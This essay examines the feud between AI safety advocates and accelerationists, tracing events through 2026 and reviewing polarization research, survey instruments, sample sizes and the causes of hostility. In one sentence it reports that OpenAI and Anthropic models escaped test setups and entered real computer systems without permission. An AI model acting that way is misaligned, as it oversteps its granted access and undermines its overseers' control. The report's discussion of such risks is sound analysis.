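# Reducing hostility between AI safety advocates and AI accelerationists

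## The two camps and how their quarrel grew

Since about 2023, people who build, fund and study artificial intelligence (AI) have argued over how fast companies should develop frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. Two camps dominate the argument. The safety camp thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and wants companies or governments to slow, test or regulate it. The pro-acceleration camp thinks faster AI development does more good than harm, and opposes most rules written specifically for AI. Both camps are small and well funded, and many of the best-known members of each come from the technology industry. The argument has also become a feud, and since September 2026 the president of the United States has openly taken one side.

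### What the safety camp wants

Many people in the safety camp, like accelerationists, expect great things from AI. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He then warned of people losing control of AI systems, criminals using them for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and severe economic disruption.

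Amodei's answer is to build carefully, which he calls "pacing". Companies would keep training models but take enough time to align them (make them reliably do what people intend) and add safeguards. Outside evaluators such as METR, an organisation that tests AI models, would work inside each company with employee-like access and check that it keeps its promises. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on speed, and governments to seek whatever deal they can with authoritarian states. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about dangerous ones. Now, he argues, an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

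Others in the camp want development to stop. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China would allow if the United States slowed down alone. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international deal. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". They differ largely over how long researchers need to learn to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. If negotiation failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

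Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, goes further than Amodei and has argued for two decades that a powerful enough AI would wipe out humanity. Many employees of the AI companies hold views closer to Amodei's. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories did not ask anyone to use those tools yet.

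### What the pro-acceleration camp wants

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is the camp's best-known strand. It first appeared in a May 2022 newsletter by four pseudonymous authors. One of its founders, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posted as "Beff Jezos" until *Forbes* identified him in December 2023. Its supporters see technological progress, especially in AI, as the best answer to poverty, war and climate change, and want civilisation to grow and use ever more energy. Most consider the danger of extinction from AI negligible. Even if it were real, they argue, many AIs competing in an open market would contain it better than a central regulator could.

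The name "effective accelerationism" plays on effective altruism, a movement that urges people to use evidence to work out how their time and money can do the most good (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Its donors have funded AI safety work for years, which is why the movement keeps coming up in this quarrel.

A more conventional case for speed relies on markets. David Sacks, an investor and podcaster who served as the White House "AI czar", wants to discipline AI companies through product liability, which makes a company pay for the harm its products cause (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He opposes requiring companies to get approval before they sell a product. Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, argues that small companies cannot afford to comply with safety rules. Because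 large companies can, people who share his view suspect the leading AI companies of wanting regulation in order to crush their rivals.

Another argument for acceleration is national competition. President Donald Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On this view, a slowdown would mostly hand China the lead. A treaty that reliably slowed China too would answer this argument but not the e/acc one, so people grouped together as accelerationists may disagree over any concrete proposal. The safety camp also finds the China argument somewhat persuasive. Amodei wrote that if companies like his do not build AI, they may leave it to authoritarian powers.

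### The people who fit neither camp

The division into two camps is a simplification, and quite a lot of people fit neither. AI ethics researchers, for example, study harms that AI already does, such as biased hiring software or unfair treatment by automated policing. Many of them want strict rules for AI companies, and many also distrust the safety camp. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects the complaints on both sides. Ethics researchers complain that safety researchers speculate about future disasters while people suffer now, come from a narrow and privileged set of backgrounds, and divert money and attention. Safety researchers reply that ethics researchers dismiss catastrophe without sound arguments and resort to insults. Yet the two groups support many of the same policies, and both think technology companies usually fail to take responsibility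 seriously.

Sceptics doubt that AI is, or soon will be, powerful enough to threaten humanity. Some think AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem more powerful, and a person can believe that and still want the companies regulated. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, has for years called warnings of existential danger overblown. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide from the news agency AFP, lists him with the accelerationists, which shows how easily doubt about the risk is mistaken for a wish to speed up AI. The guide also describes a cautious middle, where Google, Microsoft and Amazon talk about safety while working to keep regulation to a minimum, and Sam Altman's OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, warns of AI's dangers while still accelerating.

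Some critics reject the terms of the debate. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but objected to letting the winner of that race set its speed. The illustration for *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) shows Amodei and Sacks alongside Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher, and Steve Bannon, the populist Republican strategist, four people who do not fit neatly into two camps.

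### Disagreement and dislike

Political scientists distinguish issue disagreement, which is a difference in beliefs or policy preferences, from affective polarization, which is dislike and distrust of people in the opposing group. In everyday conversation, people often use "polarization" for both.

Imagine that two engineers strongly disagree about whether the government should test every large model before release. One thinks testing could prevent a disaster, and the other thinks it would delay new medicines and protect the biggest companies. If they eat lunch together and each believes the other is honest, there is almost no affective polarization between them. If they later agree that testing is a good idea, but one becomes convinced that somebody is paying the other to say so, there is hostility between them even though they agree.

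In September 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies slow down. Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, without asking for anything in return. They still disagreed about whether outside evaluators and governments should enforce the slower pace or courts should punish harm after the fact. But Sacks had also been suggesting that the alarm was a coordinated operation, and a compromise on liability law would not settle a dispute about people's honesty.

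The two reinforce each other. Bristow and colleagues warned about *sorting*, in which people's opinions on many separate questions line up into exclusive blocs. Conflict researchers treat sorting as a risk factor for destructive conflict because it makes stereotyping easier and leaves fewer "surprising validators", people who back an idea that others would expect their group to reject.

### From the pause letter to the summer of 2026

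In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit headed by the physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter calling on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk. Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a shorter statement that year on the risk of extinction from AI.

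E/acc grew alongside these warnings. During 2023 Tan and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen added "e/acc" to their social media profiles, and in October Andreessen published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". In November safety-minded colleagues at OpenAI removed Altman as chief executive, but he returned within days.

The quarrel moved into lawmaking in 2024, when the camps fought over a California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. In October 2025 Sacks, then still at the White House, accused Anthropic of scaring the public to capture its regulators. Amodei answered with a statement stressing how much Anthropic and the administration agreed on. That same month the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Tegmark has said that he invited the chief executives of all the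 US frontier companies to sign, and that none did. The 2023 statement had united people who wanted to halt AI development with people who wanted to continue it carefully, but the call for a ban divided them.

In January 2026 Amodei published a 19,000-word essay that, according to Semafor, warned against both "doomerism" and dismissing the risks. In the spring the quarrel escalated to physical attacks. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, within about a week of each other, that their models had escaped test setups and got into real computer systems without permission.

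### September 2026 and after

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight (Associated Press, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

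Amodei's pacing essay followed on Saturday 12 September, and both Altman and Musk responded favourably. Three rival chief executives had now endorsed an idea that sounded fairly radical when the Future of Life Institute proposed a version of it in 2023. The safety camp and the companies had probably never been closer in their views.

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, sorted more than 10,000 posts on X and found that long-standing lines of attack on AI safety advocates all spiked straight after Coxon's resignation. Many of the loudest accounts had ties to the AI industry, its political groups or the White House, though some commentators with no known industry ties also joined in. Johnston is not neutral, since he runs the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns against AI companies, and he acknowledges that well-funded groups are also promoting the warnings about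 AI. The timing of the backlash is therefore less open to dispute than who drove it.

President Trump joined in on Monday 14 September with posts presenting himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He likened fear of AI to the Russia investigation and his own impeachments, and accused Democrats of stoking it, Basu reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026). Later that day he told a conference of technology investors by speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over". A Pentagon account posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House reposted it. By 17 September the administration was running a pro-AI meme campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy, according to Gold's *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (2026).

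This linked the quarrel to party identity, a connection it had mostly lacked. A Republican with no opinion about AI now had a cue about which side to dislike. But the link was still loose. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) relayed a report that Trump's own officials had split over whether to rein in AI, and Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) described a Congress too divided to act.

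The companies kept moving towards restraint. On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, disclosing that Anthropic had delayed training its next model and calling for new guardrails (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In the safety camp, Lifland called it a step in the right direction that did not go far enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, but barely argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Both disagreed with Amodei at length without accusing him of lying, which is roughly what disagreement over issues looks like without much affective polarization.

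### What the camps call each other

Some of the vocabulary is older than the events of 2026, and several of the charges fly in both directions.

| Word or charge | Who uses it, and of whom | What it alleges |
|---|---|---|
| "Doomer" | Accelerationists, of people who warn of catastrophe | They are pessimists whom no evidence will cheer up |
| "Decel" | E/acc supporters, of people who want AI slowed | They oppose progress itself (the word is short for "decelerationist") |
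| "Cult" | Accelerationists, of the safety camp; critics, of e/acc | Members believe on faith and follow the group |
| "Woke" | Commentators on the tech right, of safety advocates | Safety is a cover for left-wing politics |
| "Hoax", "psyop" | Trump; Sacks and his podcast co-hosts | Somebody invented the danger or staged the alarm |
| "Regulatory capture" | Accelerationists, of Anthropic and its allies | They want rules that crush smaller rivals |
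| "Bought" | Each camp, of the other | Money explains the opinion |
| "Reckless" | The safety camp, of companies that build too fast | They accept risks on behalf of everyone else |
| "Gambling with our lives" | Coxon, of Anthropic and OpenAI | They know the danger and race anyway |

Both sides attack Anthropic. Coxon counted it among the gamblers, while the Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) called Amodei "the most annoying CEO in the country" and an effective altruist. Scribner noted that Amodei has never identified as one.

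In this list, safety advocates' harshest words mostly describe conduct, while accelerationists' more often describe character or motive. This doesn't show that the safety camp is politer. Johnston collected only posts that attacked AI safety, so his data cannot show how safety advocates talk about accelerationists, and "reckless" is still an insult to someone who believes that faster AI will save lives.

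The charge of being "bought" is the hardest to answer, partly because each camp can point to real money. Sacks speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of well-funded groups that includes former Biden officials, and donors linked to effective altruism have spent heavily on AI safety. Johnston replies that the accusation applies equally to the accusers, and Andreessen and his allies do fund political groups that favour AI growth. This funding doesn't show whether a given person is sincere, since rich people tend to fund causes they already believe in. But once people decide that an opponent has been bought, they stop treating that opponent's arguments as evidence.

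## Decide what to reduce and how to measure it

"Hostility" between the camps can mean four things. Members may dislike each other, which is a feeling. They may distrust each other, which is a belief about honesty and motives. They may behave badly, by making threats, spreading smears or refusing to talk. And they disagree about AI. Any one of these can easily exist without the others. A safety researcher can be fond of an old colleague who now runs a fast-moving startup and still distrust its safety report. A paid campaigner can call the other camp a cult without feeling much dislike for its members.

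Hostile conduct is the best thing to reduce. Threats drive people out of public life, smears make it hard for lawmakers to learn what either camp thinks, and people who refuse to talk can't find out where they agree. This conduct is bad whichever camp is right about AI, so both can work to reduce it without conceding anything.

Distrust is trickier, because it is sometimes deserved. Both camps have funders with a stake in the outcome, and a company racing its competitors has reasons to play down risks. The aim should be for people to trust their opponents about as much as the record warrants. The outside evaluators that Amodei wants would also help, since they would let sceptics check a company's claims without having to trust the company.

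Dislike between the two camps matters mostly for what it leads to, and it is worth reducing where it is based on a caricature of the other side. Reducing disagreement shouldn't be a goal. New evidence ought to change minds, but organisers who measured success by whether opinions converged would have a reason to talk one camp out of its view.

### Whether the anger is fair

Each camp has good reason to be angry if its own view is right. Safety advocates think faster AI puts everyone's life at risk, and accelerationists think slowing AI delays cures that would save lives. Asking either camp to feel warmer toward the other can therefore sound like asking it to care less about the lives at stake.

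Political scientists face the same objection. In *Beyond Polarization*, a talk at a Notre Dame conference, one of them asked why a gay person should feel warmly toward people who support restrictions on gay marriage. The speaker added that the civil rights movement did not aim to reduce polarization between segregationists and Black Americans, and asked who usually has to soften their tone. That question applies to AI too. The White House is now running memes against effective altruists, so an appeal for civility addressed only to safety advocates would be lopsided.

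In *The Aptness of Anger* (2018), the philosopher Amia Srinivasan argues that anger can be a fitting response to a wrong even when it is counterproductive. An angry speech may lose votes, for example, even though the speaker has something to be angry about. One reply is that people can recognise a wrong and act on it without hostility. *Political Rage and the Value of Valuing* (2023) offers a way to criticise runaway anger without first deciding who is right. It defends anger that expresses care for something good, provided the angry person still responds to that good in other ways. On this test, an accelerationist who is angry about delayed medicines should be pleased when safety researchers make a medical model more reliable. If the news only irritates him, his anger no longer expresses care for patients.

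I think the objection succeeds against making warmth the goal.

 It doesn't excuse threats or invented accusations, which stay wrong however justified the anger behind them.

### Whether less dislike means better conduct

Making people feel warmer toward the other side may not make them behave better, though many efforts to reduce hostility are based on the assumption that it will. Voelkel, Chu and colleagues (2022) tested this on 8,385 people in three studies, reported in *Interventions reducing affective polarization do not necessarily improve anti-democratic attitudes*. Some participants wrote about a member of the other party whom they liked and respected. Others learned what the other party's supporters really thought about a policy. Others watched a video about the friendship between Joe Biden and John McCain, while a comparison group watched one about neckties. Dislike fell by about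 2 to 4 points on a 101-point scale, but participants were no less willing to support undemocratic candidates, to suppress the other party's votes through redistricting or to condone violence.

Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023), in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*, ran five experiments with a total of about 12,300 people. Four of the experiments used a trust game. Player 1 receives some money and can send any part of it to Player 2. The researchers triple that amount, and Player 2 decides how much to send back, so two players who trust each other both end up richer. Every participant played three rounds as Player 2 and believed that Player 1 belonged to the other party. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a Player 1 who sent either a large share every round or nothing.

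The people who met generous opponents felt much warmer toward the other party and less uncomfortable about dealing with its members. They didn't become more committed to democratic norms or more supportive of bipartisanship, and their judgments of their own representatives didn't change. The fifth experiment replaced the game with corrections of misperceptions and an exercise about a friend from the other party, to check whether the results depended on the game.

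Both teams studied Americans. The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* summarises a later experiment by researchers in Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands on about 18,000 people in nine democracies. The researchers told one group that supporters of rival parties have a lot in common and asked them to name at least three similarities. This warmed feelings toward opponents by 3 to 10 points in six countries. Across all nine, people who did the exercise were less inclined to avoid opponents or approve of discrimination against them, and more supportive of opponents' right to stand in elections. Support for aggression didn't change, perhaps because it was already very low.

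Lars Erik Berntzen, one of the researchers, concluded that too much polarization is dangerous, which is a bit stronger than the country results justify. In the United States, feelings warmed by about three points, a statistically uncertain change, and conduct and democratic attitudes didn't improve. In Italy, feelings warmed, but several attitudes got worse.

Avoidance seems to be the conduct most closely tied to dislike. *Are there still limits* (2018), which repeated an earlier American study, also found that people who strongly disliked the other party avoided its members and favoured their own side's politicians, but did not endorse directly harming opponents. This suggests that warmer feelings between the AI camps could make more people willing to meet. There is much less reason to expect fewer threats, which come from a handful of people. Smears also seem unlikely to decline, since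 these studies recorded what ordinary voters told researchers, and a professional campaigner's posts may depend more on the client than on personal feelings. Anyone who wants to reduce hostile conduct should therefore measure it directly.

### The instruments

**Feeling thermometers.** A typical question, from *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), is "How would you rate your feelings toward Republicans?" Respondents move a slider from 0 (extremely cold or unfavorable) to 100 (extremely warm or favorable), then do the same for Democrats. Researchers often subtract people's ratings of the other group from their ratings of their own group and call the difference affective polarization.

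The gap between people's warmth toward their own camp and toward the other camp can shrink even when they feel no warmer toward the other camp. Suppose an accelerationist rates the safety camp 20 and his own camp 80, then falls out with his friends and lowers his own camp's rating to 65. The gap has shrunk from 60 to 45, though his rating of the safety camp hasn't changed. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a chatbot conversation raised warmth toward the other party by 4.3 points and lowered warmth toward people's own party by about 1, so the change in the gap overstated the gain in warmth toward the other party. It is safer to report both ratings and treat warmth toward the other camp as the main result.

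The answer also depends on whom respondents picture. Druckman, Klar and colleagues (2020), in *(Mis-)Estimating Affective Polarization*, surveyed Americans three times in the summer of 2019. In the second survey, of 4,076 people, they randomly varied how they described the party members that participants rated. Some participants rated just "Republicans" and "Democrats", while others rated, for example, moderate Republicans who rarely talk about politics. A separate group estimated what typical members were like, and the researchers compared these estimates with participants' descriptions of themselves.

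Nearly half of respondents (49%) thought the typical member of the other party was both ideological and often talked about politics, but only 14% of the party supporters surveyed described themselves that way. On a feeling thermometer, participants gave members of that type an average of 32 degrees, moderates who occasionally discuss politics 47, and moderates who rarely do 56. Ratings of the party label alone were close to those for the ideological members who often talk about politics, so the standard question mostly measures feelings about a party's most vocal members.

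People asked about "accelerationists" probably think of Marc Andreessen or "Beff Jezos", and people asked about "AI safety people" probably think of Eliezer Yudkowsky. A survey should therefore ask about ordinary members and well-known leaders separately. The American result may not fully carry over, because most voters rarely discuss politics, whereas people in the AI camps often discuss AI for a living, and the loudest of them have real influence over policy. Disliking those leaders may be less of a mistake than disliking an imagined average Republican.

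**Social-distance questions** measure how comfortable people would be with a friend, a neighbour or a child's spouse from the other party. For AI, the equivalents would be hiring someone from the other camp, writing a paper with them or sharing a panel. Broockman and colleagues warn that abstract questions exaggerate the influence of dislike, because respondents have no other information to use. An invitation to a particular workshop, with a date and a guest list, would be a better test than a question about "people like that".

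*Tribalism in America* describes money games that researchers ran with 1,210 Americans in May 2019. In the dictator game, a participant splits a sum with someone who has no say, and the researchers compare gifts to fellow partisans with gifts to opponents. In the trust game, the amount that Player 1 sends measures how much that player trusts the other. Voelkel and colleagues also used a "joy of destruction" game, in which people give up some of their own money to reduce an opponent's earnings.

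The advantage of money games is that a hostile answer costs the player money. But many people in both AI camps are rich, and many would recognise the games from a textbook. Asking them to divide a real research grant between two projects, one from each camp, might work better.

**Coded public posts.** The closest existing measurement of hostility over AI comes from Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. They collected 931,640 Reddit posts from 25 forums, 21 of them devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI. Their method went as follows:

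1. They wrote a codebook. A toxic post is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave the discussion, and harsh criticism of an AI company doesn't count unless it turns insulting.
2. Three researchers separately labelled the same 766 posts, recording whether each was toxic and whom it attacked.
3. They checked their agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.69 for toxicity in the forums devoted to the AI dispute. They then settled the differences by discussion.
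4. They tested ten automated labellers against the human labels and let the best one, GPT-5.4-mini, label the rest. Its kappa against the human labels was 0.72.

The labeller rated 30.0% of posts toxic in forums devoted to the dispute, compared with 4.4% in general AI forums. The rate was 35.6% in pro-AI forums and 29.1% in anti-AI ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. In pro-AI forums, 67.2% of toxic posts attacked people who oppose AI, while 46.5% of those in anti-AI forums attacked people who support it. Much of the argument in these forums is about AI-generated art, so the figures are weak evidence of how safety researchers and accelerationists treat each other.

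The method needs two changes before it would suit the AI camps. One is a separate label for accusations of bad faith made without evidence. Someone can politely call a warning about AI a hoax or say that a researcher has been bought, and coders using this codebook would probably mark both remarks as civil. Coxon's charge that companies are gambling with lives is harsh, but it describes conduct that others can examine, so it should not get the new label.

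The sample also needs to include posts that attack nobody. Johnston's 10,000 posts can show when attacks on safety advocates surged, but not what share of the conversation was hostile. The number of attacks and the hostile share can change independently. When an image generator caused a controversy in March 2025, posts in the forums Zhang and colleagues studied rose by 141%, while the toxic share hardly changed.

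### A survey of the two camps

No published survey appears to have measured how AI safety advocates and accelerationists feel about each other. In one of the nearest, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers about their attitudes to the technology, which shows that large expert samples are possible. In another, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, all from one side of the argument.

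A new survey could borrow its main question from *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), in which 1,800 Americans rated their feelings toward "people who support a different position than you on this issue". This wording avoids the labels "doomer", "decel" and even "accelerationist". Organisers would then sort respondents into camps by their answers on policy and risk, with a separate group for those who fit neither.

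| Target | What to ask or record | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike | Warmth from 0 to 100 toward ordinary members and toward leaders of each camp | Higher ratings of ordinary members |
| Distrust | Whether respondents would rely on a safety test by the other camp after reading its methods | Trust that follows the quality of the test |
| Hostile conduct | Share of posts with threats, insults or baseless accusations; invitations accepted | Fewer such posts, more acceptances |
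| Disagreement | Views on testing before release, liability law and a slowdown | No target; record any change |

Finding survey respondents is harder than writing the questions, since neither camp has a membership list. Organisers could find safety advocates among the signatories of open letters, and accelerationists among startup founders, investors and people with "e/acc" in their profiles. They should report the response rate for each source, because the angriest people may be more or less likely than others to answer. A team with members from both camps should run the survey, or one camp may refuse to take part. Organisers should also protect respondents' anonymity, because in groups this small a job title and an employer can identify someone. The survey should also ask respondents how they think the other camp feels about them.

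### How many people a test needs

The following example is illustrative. Suppose organisers want to know whether a workshop makes people warmer toward the other camp. They assign people at random to the workshop or to a comparison group, and warmth ratings have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers spread) of 25 points. Treatments tested on American partisans reduce dislike by 5.4 points on average, according to *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025), and the organisers hope to match that. They want 80% power, meaning that if the effect is real they will detect it four times out of five, and they accept the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of people needed in each group is

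2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ 5.4² ≈ 336.

That makes 672 people in all. A study that split a 350-person conference into two groups could reliably detect only differences of about 7.5 points or more, and one with 125 people, like Berg and colleagues', only about 12.5 or more. Using the gap between the two ratings would require about 686 people per group to detect the same 5.4-point change, because the gap's standard deviation was 35.7 in the survey of 1,800 Americans.

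Asking everyone the question beforehand reduces the number of people needed. If people's ratings before and after correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first rating cuts that number to about 121 per group, and the organisers could detect a difference of about 4.5 points. But the average effect fades within two weeks, so they also need a later follow-up. If a third of the attendees don't respond to it, the smallest difference the organisers can reliably detect rises to about 5.5 points, slightly more than the average effect they hoped to find.

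## Find out what is driving the hostility

The best way to reduce the hostility depends on its cause, which a survey can miss even if it measures how much the two camps dislike each other. For example, a friendly dinner won't settle a dispute over a bill, and people who think the other side is a cult may still think so after a compromise on the bill. Political scientists have argued for more than a decade about what causes dislike between political parties. The causes they propose apply reasonably well to the AI camps, and more than one probably contributes.

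### Group identity

People who see themselves as members of a group tend to think better of fellow members and worse of outsiders. In politics, social identity theory predicts that the more people identify with a party, the more they like their own side and dislike the other. In 2012 Shanto Iyengar, Gaurav Sood and Yphtach Lelkes argued that this fitted American politics better than an explanation based on policy. Democrats and Republicans had come to dislike each other far more than before, but their policy views predicted that dislike only weakly.

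In 2020 Eli Finkel and fourteen colleagues described a worse condition, political sectarianism, in which people see their opponents as alien, dislike and distrust them, and think them immoral. Together, these attitudes make losing to the other side feel intolerable and make people more willing to excuse their own side's bad conduct.

The best evidence that an opinion about one technology could do this comes from Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. *Divided by the vote* (Hobolt, Leeper and Tilley, 2020) used surveys and experiments to compare dislike between rival parties with dislike between "Leavers" and "Remainers". Many people had adopted one of these labels and said it mattered to them personally. The labels cut across party lines, yet Leavers and Remainers stereotyped each other, and showed prejudice and biased judgment, about as strongly as rival partisans did.

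There has been no vote on AI like the referendum, which asked every voter the same yes-or-no question and produced a winner and a loser. Most people have never had to choose a camp on AI, and even those who argue about it constantly don't divide neatly in two. *AI discourse analyzed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used AI to summarise 400,000 tweets from about 740 influential accounts and sorted the accounts into five groups. An outsider would place two of them, the "Pragmatic Safety Establishment" and the "High P(doom)ers" (people who think catastrophe likely), in the safety camp.

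Still, there are signs of an identity forming. The Foundation for American Innovation's commentary *Turning a Blind Eye* (October 2025) warned that AI policy was "negatively polarizing", meaning that each camp increasingly takes its positions by opposing the other's. It complained that safety advocates obsessed about the accelerationists' political funds, while accelerationists fretted about a California transparency law that it considered mostly harmless. The forum data also suggest that an identity is forming. Zhang and colleagues found that 67.5% of toxic posts in general AI forums attacked AI systems and companies, whereas toxic posts in pro-AI forums mostly attacked people.

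The White House campaign against effective altruism makes this identity partisan. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) explains that the movement is an easy target because 70% of its members leaned left in a 2024 survey, and most were male, white, young and highly educated. But the public hasn't yet split by party over AI risk. In a September *Politico* poll that Forlini cites, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, which is more than either party could account for alone.

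If identity drives the hostility, we would expect people to react more to labels than to opinions, distrust good ideas from the other camp, and dislike opponents over matters unrelated to AI.

### Disagreement over policy

A simpler explanation is that people dislike their opponents because of the policies those opponents want. People can infer a lot about someone's policy views from a party label, so an experiment that finds dislike of "a Democrat" may be measuring dislike of Democrats' policies.

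Orr and Huber (2020), in *The Policy Basis of Measured Partisan Animosity in the United States*, tried to separate the effects of party and policy views. Participants rated fictional people from short descriptions that varied in whether they included the person's party, policy views or other group memberships. Party mattered much less once participants also knew the person's policy views, while policy views kept most of their effect when participants knew the party. *Through the ideology of the beholder* similarly found that people lost interest in dealing with a peer who held extreme views, but it found limited evidence that party membership alone had this effect.

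Lelkes has published evidence for both explanations. His *Policy over party* compared reactions to a candidate's party with reactions to the candidate's ideology, and ideology had the larger effect. In 2022, however, he and Nicholas Dias answered Orr and Huber by pointing out that many policy views give away a person's party, so participants may have been reacting to party. Fiorina, a political scientist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, complains that the emotional account of polarization went from hypothesis to accepted finding too quickly. The dispute is unresolved, so it would be rash to assume that the AI camps' anger is mostly tribal.

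Separating the causes is even harder for AI, because nobody inherits a camp from their parents and "accelerationist" describes someone's policy views as well as labelling them. But organisers could adapt Orr and Huber's method by asking respondents to rate a fictional engineer. One group would learn only that he calls himself an accelerationist, another would learn only his views, and a third would learn both. If the third group rates him about the same as the second, the label adds little and respondents are reacting mainly to his views.

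His views should include a surprise, or respondents will guess the label. Sacks, who opposes approval before release but favours liability, is a useful model. Under the workshop example's assumptions, three groups would need about 1,000 people, which is a lot for such small camps. Showing each respondent several fictional engineers would reduce that number.

The events of September don't settle whether the policy explanation is right. Three chief executives moved towards the safety camp and hostility rose, which seems to count against it, but they also moved away from the accelerationists, who then had more to object to.

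### What kind of disagreement it is

If policy differences feed the hostility, it helps to know what lies beneath them. Evidence can in principle settle a dispute over forecasts, while a clash of values needs bargaining. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, took apart what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-running interview show, in 493 episodes between April 2018 and March 2026. They treated each opinion as a conclusion resting on a chain of premises of five types. Separate interviews with LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence impossible to control, supply an example of each:

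- **Factual:** nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely (Yampolskiy).
- **Forecast:** AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves (Yampolskiy).
- **Causal:** personal AI assistants will block manipulative AI messages, much as a spam filter does (LeCun).
- **Definitional:** controlling superintelligence forever amounts to building a perpetual safety machine (Yampolskiy).
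- **Evaluative:** human extinction is unacceptable. Both men accept this.

Two AI models, DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude, extracted the chains separately, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared the results and made the final decisions. This produced 1,943 conclusions. For 76% of them, the models had to fill in premises that the speaker had left unstated. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the chains, found nothing invented, and had no reservations about 196.

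On existential risk, guests reached 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The models compared 9,182 pairs of one optimistic and one pessimistic conclusion, and classified 82% as contradictory. They then looked for each pair's *root* disagreements, the ones that would remain if the others were resolved. For example, LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Settling that would resolve four of their other disagreements.

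| Type of premise | Share of the premises in these arguments | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The guests argued mostly about how AI works and what will happen, and much less about present facts or what is good. Pessimists typically said that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. Optimists answered that nobody has a credible near-term path to superintelligence, or that engineers design AI, so it lacks the drives evolution gave animals. Forecasts also made up 47.8% of the root disagreements about jobs. The argument over AI companions seemed to involve values and definitions more, such as whether an artificial friendship counts as a real one, but that part of the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

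This counts against one of the uglier suspicions in the quarrel, that the other side doesn't care whether people live or die. It also fits what forecasters found when they worked through their differences in person. But several things limit how far the result reaches:

- Fridman chooses his guests, and many are scientists and technologists, who may reach for causal arguments more than a lobbyist or an activist would.
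- A long interview with a friendly host also doesn't show how people argue with opponents, or what they privately think.
- "Optimist" and "accelerationist" are different things, as LeCun's case shows.
- Two of the three AI models come from companies that are parties to the quarrel.

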